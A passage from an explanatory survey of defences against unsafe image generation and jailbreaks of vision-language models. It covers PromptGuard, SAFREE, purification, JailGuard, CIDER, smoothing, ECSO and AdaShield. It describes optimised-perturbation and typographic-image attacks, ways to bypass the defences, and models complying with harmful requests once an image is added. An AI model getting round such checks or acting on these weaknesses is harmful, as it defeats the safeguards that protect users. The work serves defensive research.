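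Training starts from 789 malicious prompts and the pictures they produce. An image-editing method makes a safer version of each picture, changing the objectionable part and keeping the layout. For a sexual picture, for example, it aims at a fully dressed person in the same scene. The generator's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the extra embedding. It encourages the network to predict noise well for the safe picture and badly for the original. In simplified form, with $\epsilon_\theta$ for the denoising network and $c$ for the encoded prompt including the soft prompt, the loss is

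$$L_m = (1-\lambda)\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{safe}}, c) - \epsilon^{\text{safe}} \rVert^2 - \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{orig}}, c) - \epsilon^{\text{orig}} \rVert^2$$

The paper prints plain differences instead of squared errors, but the explanation only makes sense with some measure of error. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on moving away from the original picture. A second loss uses 200 harmless prompts to train the network to keep generating the same pictures for them as before.

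Yuan and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, then attached all four to every prompt. The average share of unsafe pictures fell from 39.21% to 5.84%. It fell from 71.17% to 1.50% for sexual prompts but only from 36.17% to 12.17% for political ones. The average with the defence was similar, 6.18%, when measured with a second automatic judge. Generation took 1.39 seconds, about as long as without the defence.

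On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell slightly, from 26.52 to 25.96. The paper claims a better score than all the other protected models, but three of them score higher in its table, including Stable Diffusion with its standard safety checker, at 26.46.

Making the defence stronger can make pictures match their prompts less well. With a soft prompt for political content alone, raising $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.7 reduced unsafe pictures from 16% to 6%, but also lowered the CLIP score from 25.48 to 22.29. A higher $\lambda$ does not always reduce unsafe pictures either. For sexual content, the unsafe share was 12% at $\lambda = 0.4$, 30.5% at 0.5 and 9% at 0.6, so a developer would have to test each soft prompt rather than choose $\lambda$ by theory.

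Yuan and colleagues also added self-harm as a fifth category, for which 44.5% of pictures were unsafe without a defence. A soft prompt trained on self-harm reduced this to 23.5%, but the four original soft prompts, none of them trained on that category, reduced it even further, to 14.5%. All five together reduced it to 10.33%. Yuan and colleagues see this as evidence that the method extends easily to new categories. It also suggests that the soft prompts push pictures towards generally inoffensive content rather than removing one concept at a time.

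PromptGuard is an input transformation but not an adaptive defence, because it adds the same soft prompt to every user's prompt. It suits generators hosted by a company better than openly released ones, since anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the soft prompt out. Yuan and colleagues point to Patronus, a later method from 2025, for defending against attackers with access to the model's internals.

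### Removing a direction from the prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes only the tokens that seem to cause the problem, without any training. The operator supplies phrases for an unwanted concept, and the text encoder turns them into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $C$. The matrix $P_C = C(C^TC)^{-1}C^T$ projects any embedding onto the subspace these vectors span.

To find the responsible tokens, SAFREE leaves out each token $i$ in turn, averages the remaining embeddings into $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$, and computes how far the average lies from the subspace:

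$$d_i = \lVert (I - P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i} \rVert$$

If the rest of the prompt lies further away once a token is gone, that token was pulling the prompt towards the concept. SAFREE flags the token if $d_i$ is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens. It then replaces the token's embedding $p_i$ with

$$P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p_i$$

The factor $(I - P_C)$ removes the part of the embedding that lies in the concept's subspace. If the concept lay along the first of two axes, this factor would turn (0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6). $P_I$ then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's averages, to keep it close to something the generator can use. This second projection can restore a little of what the first removed, so the final embedding is not always exactly orthogonal to the concept, although the paper describes it as orthogonal.

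SAFREE also adjusts how many denoising steps use the edited embeddings. With $p$ for the original prompt and $p_{\text{proj}}$ for its projected version, the cut-off is

$$t' = 10 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

A bigger change to the prompt gives a later cut-off. Since cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, $t'$ can only range from 5 to about 8.8, so the cut-off varies less than the word "adaptive" suggests. The choice of tokens does more than the cut-off to fit the defence to the prompt. A last component weakens some coarse features of the developing picture where the edited prompt has strengthened them.

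Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that elicit nudity. The attack success rate fell from 17.8% to 3.4% on I2P, a collection of inappropriate prompts, and from 83.1% to 11.4% on Ring-A-Bell, a set of computed attack prompts. It remained higher on two other computed sets, falling from 98.7% to 38.4% on P4D and from 95.7% to 58.5% on MMA-Diffusion. On Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator with a different architecture, SAFREE reduced the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 52.8% to 16.5%.

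PromptGuard reports an attack success rate of 5.53% on MMA-Diffusion, about a tenth of SAFREE's, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Both papers also report tests of UCE, which edits concepts out of the generator's weights, on MMA-Diffusion prompts with the same generator. Yoon and colleagues' SAFREE paper gives an attack success rate of 86.7% against UCE, while Yuan and colleagues' PromptGuard paper gives 11.06%. Different detectors and settings presumably explain the gap. Neither paper compares SAFREE and PromptGuard directly.

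### Do harmful meanings lie together?

Latent Guard and SAFREE both assume that prompts with similar harmful meanings have embeddings in the same region. CLIP's text encoder satisfies this assumption only in part. When Liu, Khakzar and colleagues plotted CLIP embeddings of safe and unsafe CoPro prompts, the two groups were mixed. CLIPScore also separated safe from unsafe prompts poorly, with a synonym AUC of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. This is not surprising, because a safe caption and an unsafe one can share most of their content even if one describes a kiss and the other a murder.

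After Latent Guard's training, the plot showed two clearly separate groups, but the researchers had given the network the correct concept for each pair of prompts. In use, the system has to compare each prompt with every concept on the list, and one accidental match is enough to block the prompt. The AUC figures are therefore more realistic evidence. They support the assumption for a space trained for the purpose, but not for an encoder without that training.

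SAFREE uses the encoder unmodified. It partly avoids the problem by checking individual tokens instead of classifying whole prompts, and the lower attack rates show that the concept's subspace captures something about the concept. But its test compares tokens only with others in the same prompt and sets no minimum level of harm, so a token in a harmless prompt can still be edited if it stands out by more than 1%.

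### What is left of the request

The transforming defences also assume that they can remove the harmful part of a prompt and keep the legitimate request. Both papers support this mostly with example pictures. Their quality scores come from ordinary captions with nothing harmful to remove, so they show that the defences do little damage to harmless prompts, but not how much of the legitimate request survives when a prompt also contains harmful content. Yuan and colleagues did not run a large human evaluation because they did not want to expose people to the pictures.

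SAFREE's ablation compared its full method, which uses projection, with replacing each flagged token with an empty embedding, which is close to deleting the word. Blanking allowed 43.0% of the P4D attacks and 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion attacks, while the full method allowed 38.4% and 58.5%. Blanking was therefore safer on MMA-Diffusion, and the main benefit of projection was slightly better pictures, with a CLIP score of 31.1 compared with 30.9 for blanking.

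Yoon and colleagues also tested the assumption more directly by trying to remove one artist's style and leave others alone. They asked GPT-4o to identify the artist from each picture. With SAFREE set to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised it in 35% of the relevant pictures, down from 95%. Its accuracy on other artists also fell, from 95% to 85%.

In the same experiment with Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, recognition of her style fell from 80% to 40%, while recognition of the other artists' styles fell only from 83% to 78%. But pictures in the other artists' styles changed almost as much as those in hers, by 0.39 compared with 0.40 on a measure of visual change where 0 means identical. UCE changed pictures in the other artists' styles by only 0.03, but it did not reduce recognition of McKernan's style at all.

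OpenAI warned that rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". In one of its examples, the system added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a prompt about tiny potato kings and their potato citizens, because it was meant to specify people's appearance and did so even though the scene had no people. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of a man reading a newspaper in a park also changed the park.

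*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment that measured this drawback. The researchers showed each of 1,893 participants a picture and asked them to make at least ten attempts to reproduce it, with a bonus for the best results. They randomly assigned people to DALL·E 2, to DALL·E 3 with its automatic rewriting, or to DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. They did not tell participants that rewriting might happen. To score a prompt, they generated ten pictures from it and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target.

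Users of DALL·E 3 without automatic rewriting came closer to the target pictures than users of DALL·E 2. Rewriting erased 58% of that improvement. The hidden instruction did not stop all rewriting, so the true loss may be larger. The targets were ordinary business, design and architecture images, so rewriting worsened results for people with acceptable requests.

The experiment doesn't isolate how much rewriting for safety interferes with what users ask for. It used OpenAI's default rewriting, which was meant largely to improve quality, and a rewriter that changed only forbidden content would presumably interfere less. Reproducing an exact picture is also a demanding test, since any added detail counts against the result. A few extra details may be welcome to someone who wants a nice picture of a concert, but not to someone who has carefully described a drain-cleaner label.

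People can correct an unwanted change to a prompt only if they can see it. Microsoft's service returned the rewritten text to developers in a field called "revised_prompt", so a developer could display it and let the user object. PromptGuard and SAFREE change embeddings instead of text, so there is no revised sentence to show.

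## 2023–2024: altering image pixels to break optimised perturbations

A defence that checks or rewrites only the text prompt does nothing about an optimised perturbation in the image. The first defences against these perturbations came from research on image classifiers, where they had been a problem for about a decade. These defences alter the pixels before the model receives the image.

### Why a finely tuned pattern may not survive

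An optimised perturbation often changes each pixel only slightly, but the attacker computes all the changes together to affect a particular model. For example, it might change four neighbouring pixels from a brightness of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, to 108, 92, 108 and 92. A blur that averages neighbouring pixels returns them to 100. The same blur only softens the edges of a printed letter with strokes 20 pixels wide.

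Other simple transformations rely on the same difference. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail, and resizing recalculates every pixel from its neighbours. Adding random noise can mask the attacker's changes.

Diffusion purification adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind Stable Diffusion. With $x_0$ for the original picture and $\eta$ for random noise, the noisy picture is

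$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

The original picture has a weight of 0.87 at a noise level $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ of 0.5, and 0.66 at a noise level of 0.75. The noise should drown out the perturbation, and the diffusion model, trained on ordinary pictures, should then restore an ordinary picture. More noise removes more of the perturbation but leaves more detail for the diffusion model to fill in. On the drain-cleaner label, it might well restore the bottle but get the fifteen minutes wrong.

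### The 2018 objection: hidden gradients

Attackers usually compute a perturbation from the gradient, which measures how slight changes to each pixel would affect the model's output. A transformation can make this gradient useless without making the model more robust. JPEG compression, for example, rounds values, so a tiny change to a pixel often has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient then makes no progress, and the defence looks strong even though harmful perturbations still exist.

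*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three versions of this problem. Some defences, such as rounding, have no usable gradient. Others make the gradient random, for example by transforming each picture differently. Others process the picture through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The researchers examined nine defences said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. With attacks designed for each kind, they defeated six completely and the seventh partially.

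The broken defences included direct predecessors of the methods later used for vision-language models. Under attack, a classifier defended by Guo and colleagues' set of transformations, which included JPEG compression, had 0% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, as did one defended by Xie and colleagues' random resizing. Song and colleagues' defence, which cleaned pictures with a generative model much as diffusion purification does, kept 9% accuracy on a dataset of small pictures.

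The paper also lists five warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as an attack that does not become more successful when the attacker is allowed to change the pixels more. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, because the list does not cover every case. They add that defences that inject random noise often get most of their apparent robustness from hidden gradients.

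### Purification in vision-language models

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested DiffPure, an existing purification method, on the 2023 open vision-language model MiniGPT-4. They paired each attack image with 1,225 text prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations and judged the outputs with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. With an ordinary picture, 34.8% of the outputs were toxic in at least one way. The table gives this share for the attack images before and after purification.

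| Largest change to a pixel value | No purification | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32 of 255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64 of 255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that all three noise levels bring toxicity back to the level of an ordinary picture. That holds for most of the table, but with the faintest perturbation, two of the three noise levels left toxicity 13 to 15 percentage points above an ordinary picture's. Oddly, the faintest perturbation was the hardest to remove, and the paper does not explain why. The attack reuses one image for many prompts, so each row probably depends on very few images. A second classifier, Detoxify, gave much the same pattern.

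Qi and colleagues computed the attack images against MiniGPT-4 without the purifier, so the experiment doesn't address the 2018 objection. They warn that the defence might be less effective against an attacker who knows about it. Anyone who runs the model themselves can also leave out the purifier, just as they can leave out PromptGuard's soft prompt.

At best, purification restores a model's behaviour on clean images, which in 2023 was often unsafe. When Qi and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 harmful instructions with an ordinary image, it followed 26.2% of those asking for attacks on a group's identity and 50.1% of those about violence or crime.

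Weng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 200 harmful questions. By one of their two judges, the model gave harmful answers to 29% of them when it received only the text, 59% when a blank image was added, and 58.5% with one of the optimised perturbations. The mere presence of an image seems to have weakened the model's refusals. A purifier could hardly have helped with the blank image, because it contained nothing to remove.

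### JailGuard: do the answers agree?

Transformations can also be used to detect attacks. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that altering an input disrupts an attack more easily than an ordinary request. The system makes eight altered copies of an input, gets the model's answer to each and checks whether the answers agree. For images, it chooses at random between rotation, blurring and posterisation (reducing the number of colours), with probabilities of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.21 respectively.

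JailGuard converts each answer into a vector $V_i$ and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, $S_{i,j} = \cos(V_i, V_j)$. It then divides each row of similarities by its sum, which gives every answer a profile of how closely it resembles all the others:

$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{i,k}}{\lVert S_{i,\cdot} \rVert_1}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, compares the profiles:

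$$D_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

JailGuard flags the input if any $D_{i,j}$ reaches a threshold, which is 0.025 for images and 0.02 for text.

Suppose JailGuard makes only three copies of an attack image. Two still produce harmful answers and the third produces a refusal. The harmful answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.7 to the refusal. The first answer's row is (1, 0.95, 0.7), which normalises to (0.38, 0.36, 0.26). The refusal's row is (0.7, 0.7, 1), which normalises to (0.29, 0.29, 0.42). The divergence between the two normalised rows is about 0.051, so JailGuard flags the input.

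Suppose someone submits the photograph of the drain cleaner. If all three answers give fifteen minutes and have similarities of 0.95 to each other, the largest divergence is about 0.001 and the question passes. But if one copy is so blurred that the model says it can't read the label, that answer might have a similarity of only 0.7 to the others. The divergence would again be 0.051, and JailGuard would block a harmless question.

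If the model refuses every copy, the answers agree, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags an input when all the answers contain a refusal phrase. It has no similar remedy when the model complies with every copy. The method therefore depends on the model's safety training producing at least one refusal once the attack has been disturbed.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard with MiniGPT-4 on 600 harmless inputs and 400 attack images that had already succeeded against the model. Half of the attack images used optimised perturbations and half were typographic. JailGuard caught 88.25% of the attacks and classified 82.9% of all inputs correctly. The best alternative they tried was the harm check from Gou and colleagues' method, applied only to the input. It caught 34% of the attacks and classified 70.7% of all inputs correctly.

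The published precision of 74% implies that JailGuard also flagged about 124 of the 600 harmless inputs, or one in five. Zhang and colleagues used 1.5 harmless inputs per attack to imitate real use, but attacks presumably make up a much smaller share of the inputs most services receive. If one input in a hundred were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 23 false alarms for every attack caught.

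Some false alarms occur because the model's answers vary even when the input is unaltered. For example, a request to suggest names for a chat group produces different answers each time. Using more copies does not solve this. In a smaller test, raising the number of copies from 2 to 32 increased the share of image attacks caught from 60% to 100%, but overall accuracy did not rise in the same way. One disagreement is enough to flag an input, and 32 answers form 496 pairs, compared with 28 for eight answers.

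Zhang and colleagues advise developers to tune the settings for their own model, but *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses the standard eight copies and two thresholds in its reimplementation. The underlying idea, consistency across variants, is still among the defence principles in Chen and colleagues' 2026 survey.

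### CIDER: does the picture move away from the question?

In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) propose CIDER, a detector that compares the embedding of the picture with that of the question and does not need the model's answers. They reasoned that a perturbation designed to make a model answer harmful questions should bring the picture's embedding closer to those of such questions, and that denoising should move it away again.

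They checked this with 40 harmful questions, five attack images and five ordinary photographs. The attack images were almost always more similar to a given question than the photographs were, but similarity varied so much between questions that no single cut-off separated the two groups. The change in similarity during denoising separated them better.

CIDER therefore runs a diffusion-based denoiser for 350 steps and measures the similarity after every 50. With $E_{\text{text}}$ for the embedding of the question, $E_{\text{img}(o)}$ for the original picture, $E_{\text{img}(d)}$ for a denoised version and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ for cosine similarity, it refuses the request if

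$$\langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{img}(o)}\rangle - \langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{img}(d)}\rangle > \tau$$

for any of the denoised versions. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ so that 95% of ordinary photographs passed. The table uses invented similarities and a threshold of 0.05.

| Input | Similarity before | Lowest similarity after | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph, unrelated question | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 | Allowed |
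| First attack image | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 | Refused |
| Second attack image | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Refused |
| Drain-cleaner photograph, question about rinsing | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 | Refused |
| Typographic image | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | Allowed |

A cut-off based on the first column of numbers would fail because the second attack image starts out further from its question than the holiday photograph does. A cut-off based on the drop catches both attacks. One of the last two rows is a false alarm, and the other is a missed attack.

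In the main experiment, CIDER detected 79.69% of the attack pairs. It reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. Since CIDER missed about 20% of the pairs, LLaVA-1.5 must have declined or otherwise failed to answer harmfully in those cases. CIDER detected 93.87% of attacks that used another kind of optimised perturbation.

Xu and colleagues also ran JailGuard on their attack images. It detected 32.25% with InstructBLIP, which they describe as poorly aligned, and 94% with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, as one would expect of a method that needs the model to refuse. It also multiplied the time per answer by more than eight, whereas CIDER added about one second. (In Weng and colleagues' later shared benchmark, CIDER was among the best defences against optimised perturbations and JailGuard the weakest overall.)

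The diffusion model was not essential. With a conventional filter from the 2000s, which averages similar patches of a picture, the attack success rate averaged 5.13% across four models, compared with 3.16% with the diffusion model. Nearly all the difference came from LLaVA-1.5. The models also did somewhat worse on ordinary questions with the older filter.

CIDER lowered scores on MM-Vet, a test of everyday questions about pictures, by about 30%. That is much more than expected from a threshold that lets 95% of ordinary photographs through. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to outright refusals. The threshold may also have contributed, because they set it using harmful questions and unrelated photographs. A person asking about drain cleaner normally sends a picture of it, so the similarity between question and picture starts high and can fall when denoising removes the detail the question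 is about.

They also tried a gentler version that let the model answer from the denoised picture instead of refusing. It hardly affected the MM-Vet scores but protected the model much less. The weaker protection fits Weng and colleagues' result with the blank image: if LLaVA-1.5 often answers harmful questions about a clean picture, cleaning the picture will not make it refuse. CIDER's success therefore comes more from blocking than from restoring the model's aligned behaviour.

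### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

JailGuard's and CIDER's results describe particular attacks. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published for image classifiers in 2019, offers a mathematical guarantee against all perturbations up to a certain size. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. With $f$ for the original classifier, the smoothed one is

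$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the result cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker found the perturbation, so it avoids the problem of hidden gradients. In practice, the system has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

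Qi and colleagues gave three reasons in 2023 why certified defences are hard to apply to models like MiniGPT-4. The defences require too much computation at that scale. Most of them also need a fixed set of classes, while a language model produces open-ended text. Finally, they assume small perturbations, but an attacker attempting a jailbreak may not care whether the image looks strange.

The lack of classes is perhaps the easiest obstacle to get round. A developer could have a judge label each answer as a refusal or compliance, then certify that label. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request for 90% of the noisy copies, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and pixel values from 0 to 1. The certified radius is then $R = 0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole picture. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who alters every value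 equally can change each by about a fifth of one brightness step (out of 255) within this radius. The faintest perturbation in Qi and colleagues' test could change each value by up to 16 steps, a distance of up to 24.

The certificate guarantees that the majority verdict stays the same, whether or not it is correct. If the model complies with a harmful request when the picture is clean, the certificate preserves that verdict too. Each certificate applies to a single question and does not cover changes to its wording. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote rather than to any single answer. In the example, one noisy copy in ten still leads to a harmful answer, so the system must refuse whenever the majority does.

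Voting also multiplies the computation required. LLaVA-1.5 took 6.39 seconds per answer in Xu and colleagues' test, so processing a thousand noisy copies one after another would take almost two hours.

A majority vote and JailGuard can give different results for the same set of answers. Zhang and colleagues tried SmoothLLM, a defence that applies smoothing to prompts, on a text attack. Only one of the eight altered prompts led to a refusal, so the majority vote let the attack through. JailGuard can flag an attack because of a single refusal, which helps it catch more attacks but also makes it more likely to block harmless questions.

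### Harm that survives blurring

Purification and CIDER rely on the harm being in a fragile signal and the picture being safe without it. Neither condition holds for a typographic image. Models can usually still read its letters after mild blurring, compression or denoising. A good purifier should even preserve them, because it is meant to restore whatever a normal picture would contain. The typographic image in the CIDER table passes because denoising barely changes its meaning. Xu and colleagues designed the detector for optimised perturbations and say that its effect on other attacks is uncertain.

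Smoothing has the same limit. Turning one white pixel black changes the image by a distance of 1.73, more than five times the radius in the example, and writing a sentence in the image requires thousands of such changes.

JailGuard is a partial exception because it looks for changes in the answers rather than a particular kind of pattern. Rotation can make writing hard for a model to read, which may be enough to change one of the eight answers. But stronger alterations also damage harmless pictures. A blur that makes a harmful sentence illegible would also erase "wait 15 minutes, then rinse" from the drain-cleaner label. This is one reason other researchers turned to converting the picture into text.

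## From 2024: turning images into text and adding defensive prompts

Instead of altering a picture's pixels, a defence can withhold the picture from the model. In March 2024, Gou and colleagues reported a comparison suggesting that this could also restore a model's refusals. They gave five open vision-language models the malicious questions in VLSafe, once with the innocent photographs that accompany them and once without. With the photographs, every model except Qwen-VL-Chat gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without them, all five gave harmless answers close to 100% of the time.

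The models could evidently refuse, but mostly failed to when an image was present. Gou and colleagues suspect that image vectors move the input away from the kind of text on which the models learned to refuse.

The models were also fairly good at recognising harmful answers. Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them harmful, and asked each model to identify the harmful ones. Accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 96.6%, with LLaVA itself at 95.0%. LLaVA's accuracy fell to 75.6% when it was given only the question and the picture, probably because harm is more explicit in an answer than in a request. The test was easier than it sounds, though, because all 500 safe answers came from ordinary questions in LLaVA's training data. The models never had to distinguish a harmful answer from a sensible one about a dangerous subject.

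### ECSO's four steps

ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") is Gou and colleagues' method for using both abilities. It needs no training and no other model. With $F$ for the model, $v$ for the image, $x$ for the question and $P$ for fixed prompt templates, the steps are:

$$\tilde{y} = F(v, x)$$
$$s = F\big(v, P_{\text{det}}(x, \tilde{y})\big)$$
$$c = F\big(v, P_{\text{trans}}(x)\big)$$
$$y = F\big(\varnothing, P_{\text{gen}}(c, x)\big)$$

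The model first produces an answer $\tilde{y}$, then gives a yes-or-no verdict $s$ on whether that answer is harmful. If the verdict is yes, the model writes a caption $c$ with the question in mind and produces a second answer $y$ based on the caption alone. The final prompt tells the model to answer "in a HARMLESS and ETHICAL way", and the user receives the new answer without a further check.

The middle column of the table follows an example from the paper, in which the picture contains a written request and the user types only a question about the steps of "this activity". The last column is a made-up example of a false alarm.

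| Step | Typographic request for help with bank fraud | Drain-cleaner photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Harmful instructions | Wait 15 minutes |
| Judge the answer | Harmful | Harmful (a mistake) |
| Caption the picture | A phrase about breaking into a bank account appears in black letters | A bottle marked POISON, with an instruction to wait 15 minutes and rinse |
| Answer from the caption | Refusal | Wait 15 minutes |

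Every input needs two passes through the model, and a flagged input needs two more. If the model flags a share $p$ of inputs, the average is $2 + 2p$ passes, or 2.1 for a service that flags 5% of its inputs. The judging pass should be quick because the model only has to produce one word. JailGuard, by comparison, needs at least eight answers per input.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B

The table gives harmless rates for eight scenarios from MM-SafetyBench. When the researchers wrote the same requests as text, without the picture, the model's harmless rate was 81.9%.

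| What the picture contains | Undefended | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| A generated picture of the subject | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| The request as written text | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| A generated picture with the text below it | 48.8% | 86.4% |

The paper misprints the undefended average in the last row too, as 32.1%, but its individual figures and reported gain give 48.8%. On VLSafe, ECSO raised the harmless rate by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. The other four models improved too. On pictures with text below them, their averages rose from 43.9–54.0% to 78.5–85.3%.

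Gou and colleagues measured false alarms on three collections of ordinary questions about pictures. The share of questions wrongly flagged ranged from 0% for InternLM-XComposer on two of the collections to 4.59% for Qwen-VL-Chat on MM-Vet (10 of 218 questions). Scores on these collections hardly changed. These results are reassuring for ordinary questions, but the collections were not designed to contain harmless questions that sound dangerous.

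Because ECSO leaves most harmless inputs alone, the overall scores also show little about how much information a caption loses. The model ShareGPT4V, which wrongly flagged 4.24% of MMBench questions, allows a rough estimate. Its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 66.1% with ECSO, and to 65.8% when the captioning prompt left out the question. If only the answers to flagged questions could change, the net loss was about one correct answer per ten flagged questions with ECSO's captions, and one per six with generic captions. In one of the paper's examples, the user asked where two elephants were standing, but the generic caption left that out.

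Captioning still serves users better than refusing. When Gou and colleagues replaced the last two steps with a standard refusal, LLaVA's MM-Vet score fell from 30.6 to 30.0.

### How much depends on removing the picture

To test whether removing the picture mattered, Gou and colleagues ran a version of ECSO in which the model received both the caption and the picture in the last step. On VLSafe, LLaVA's harmless rate was 85.6% with the picture and 91.8% without it. They conclude that removing the picture is the key to safer answers.

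The figures support a more modest conclusion, because LLaVA started at about 20% and most of the gain remained when the picture was kept. At least on VLSafe, much of the gain must come from the other changes, which are a second attempt, a caption and an explicit instruction to be harmless. Gou and colleagues report a larger drop on MM-SafetyBench, where the picture itself contains the request. This makes sense because the caption makes the request explicit only if the model relies on the caption.

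The instruction probably also explains why ECSO often did better than the model did with text alone, which should not happen if ECSO only restores text-only refusals. For requests about malware, LLaVA's harmless rate was 47.7% with text alone and 86.4% when ECSO processed a typographic image. Gou and colleagues attribute such cases to the words "HARMLESS and ETHICAL". They also found that adding the instruction without the rest of ECSO helped but did not solve the problem.

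The captioning step is also vulnerable, because the model still receives the image at that point. In one example with an optimised perturbation, MiniGPT-4 wrote hate speech instead of a caption. The model still refused at the final step, since the harmful content was now in plain text. An attacker who knew about ECSO would more likely target the judging step, because an answer that the model judges safe goes straight to the user.

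### AdaShield: a warning before the question

If an instruction does much of the work, a simpler defence is to put one in front of every question and leave the picture in place. *AdaShield* (2024), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, takes this approach to typographic images and similar attacks. With $P$ for the defensive prompt and $Q$ for the user's question, the model receives

$$\widehat{Q} = P \oplus Q$$

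where $\oplus$ means joining two texts. In the static version, AdaShield-S, people write $P$ by hand. It tells the model to examine the picture and the question step by step, to refuse if either has a harmful purpose, and otherwise to answer normally. This is an input transformation, but not an adaptive defence, since every input gets the same words.

The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, starts with a small set of malicious examples and a language model called the defender. The target model answers an example using the current defensive prompt. If the answer is harmful, the defender uses the answer and the failed prompt to write an improved one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first prompt failed on a sexual request, so the defender added rules about sexual content and gave a reason for the change. Repeating this for many examples produces a pool of prompts, each suited to a kind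 of attack.

When a user's request arrives, the system picks the prompt whose example most resembles it. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests safety in longer conversations, also describes adding no prompt if the similarity is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the pool has one prompt for fraud and one for dangerous chemicals. A typographic request about forged cheques scores 0.85 against the fraud example and 0.40 against the chemicals example, so it gets the fraud prompt. The drain-cleaner photograph scores 0.20 and 0.65, so it gets no prompt. If it scored 0.75 against the chemicals example, the model would receive a stern warning about chemicals along with a harmless question, and the user would depend on the model following the prompt's clause about answering normally.

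Wang and colleagues reported these attack success rates for AdaShield-A on three models from 2023. FigStep is a set of typographic requests.

| Model | FigStep, undefended | FigStep, defended | MM-SafetyBench, undefended | MM-SafetyBench, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.5% | 10.5% | 75.8% | 15.2% |
| CogVLM | 85.2% | 0% | 83.6% | 1.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 95.7% | 0% | 65.8% | 0% |

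Weng and colleagues measured an average success rate of 3.5% with the fixed prompt and 2.0% with the pool, so the pool may help less than one would expect given its elaborate construction.

ECSO assumes that a model cannot refuse reliably while it is processing a picture, whereas AdaShield assumes that it can if it is first told to look for harm. The 85.6% result in ECSO's own ablation, which kept the picture visible, fits AdaShield's assumption rather well. However, AdaShield depends on how well the model reads the picture and follows instructions, which varies between models.

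### A judge that never sees the picture

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, doubted that vision-language models were reliable enough to judge safety, so they used a text-only language model instead. In their LLM-Pipeline, this detector reads the user's question and, optionally, a caption written by the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. If the detector refuses, the system rejects the request. Otherwise, a separate vision-language model sees the original image and answers.

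Unlike ECSO's caption, this one helps decide whether the model should answer, and the model does not have to answer from it. A vague caption of the drain-cleaner photograph would not make the answer worse, because the answering model can still read "15 minutes" on the label. The drawback is that the system blocks whatever it considers harmful instead of transforming it.

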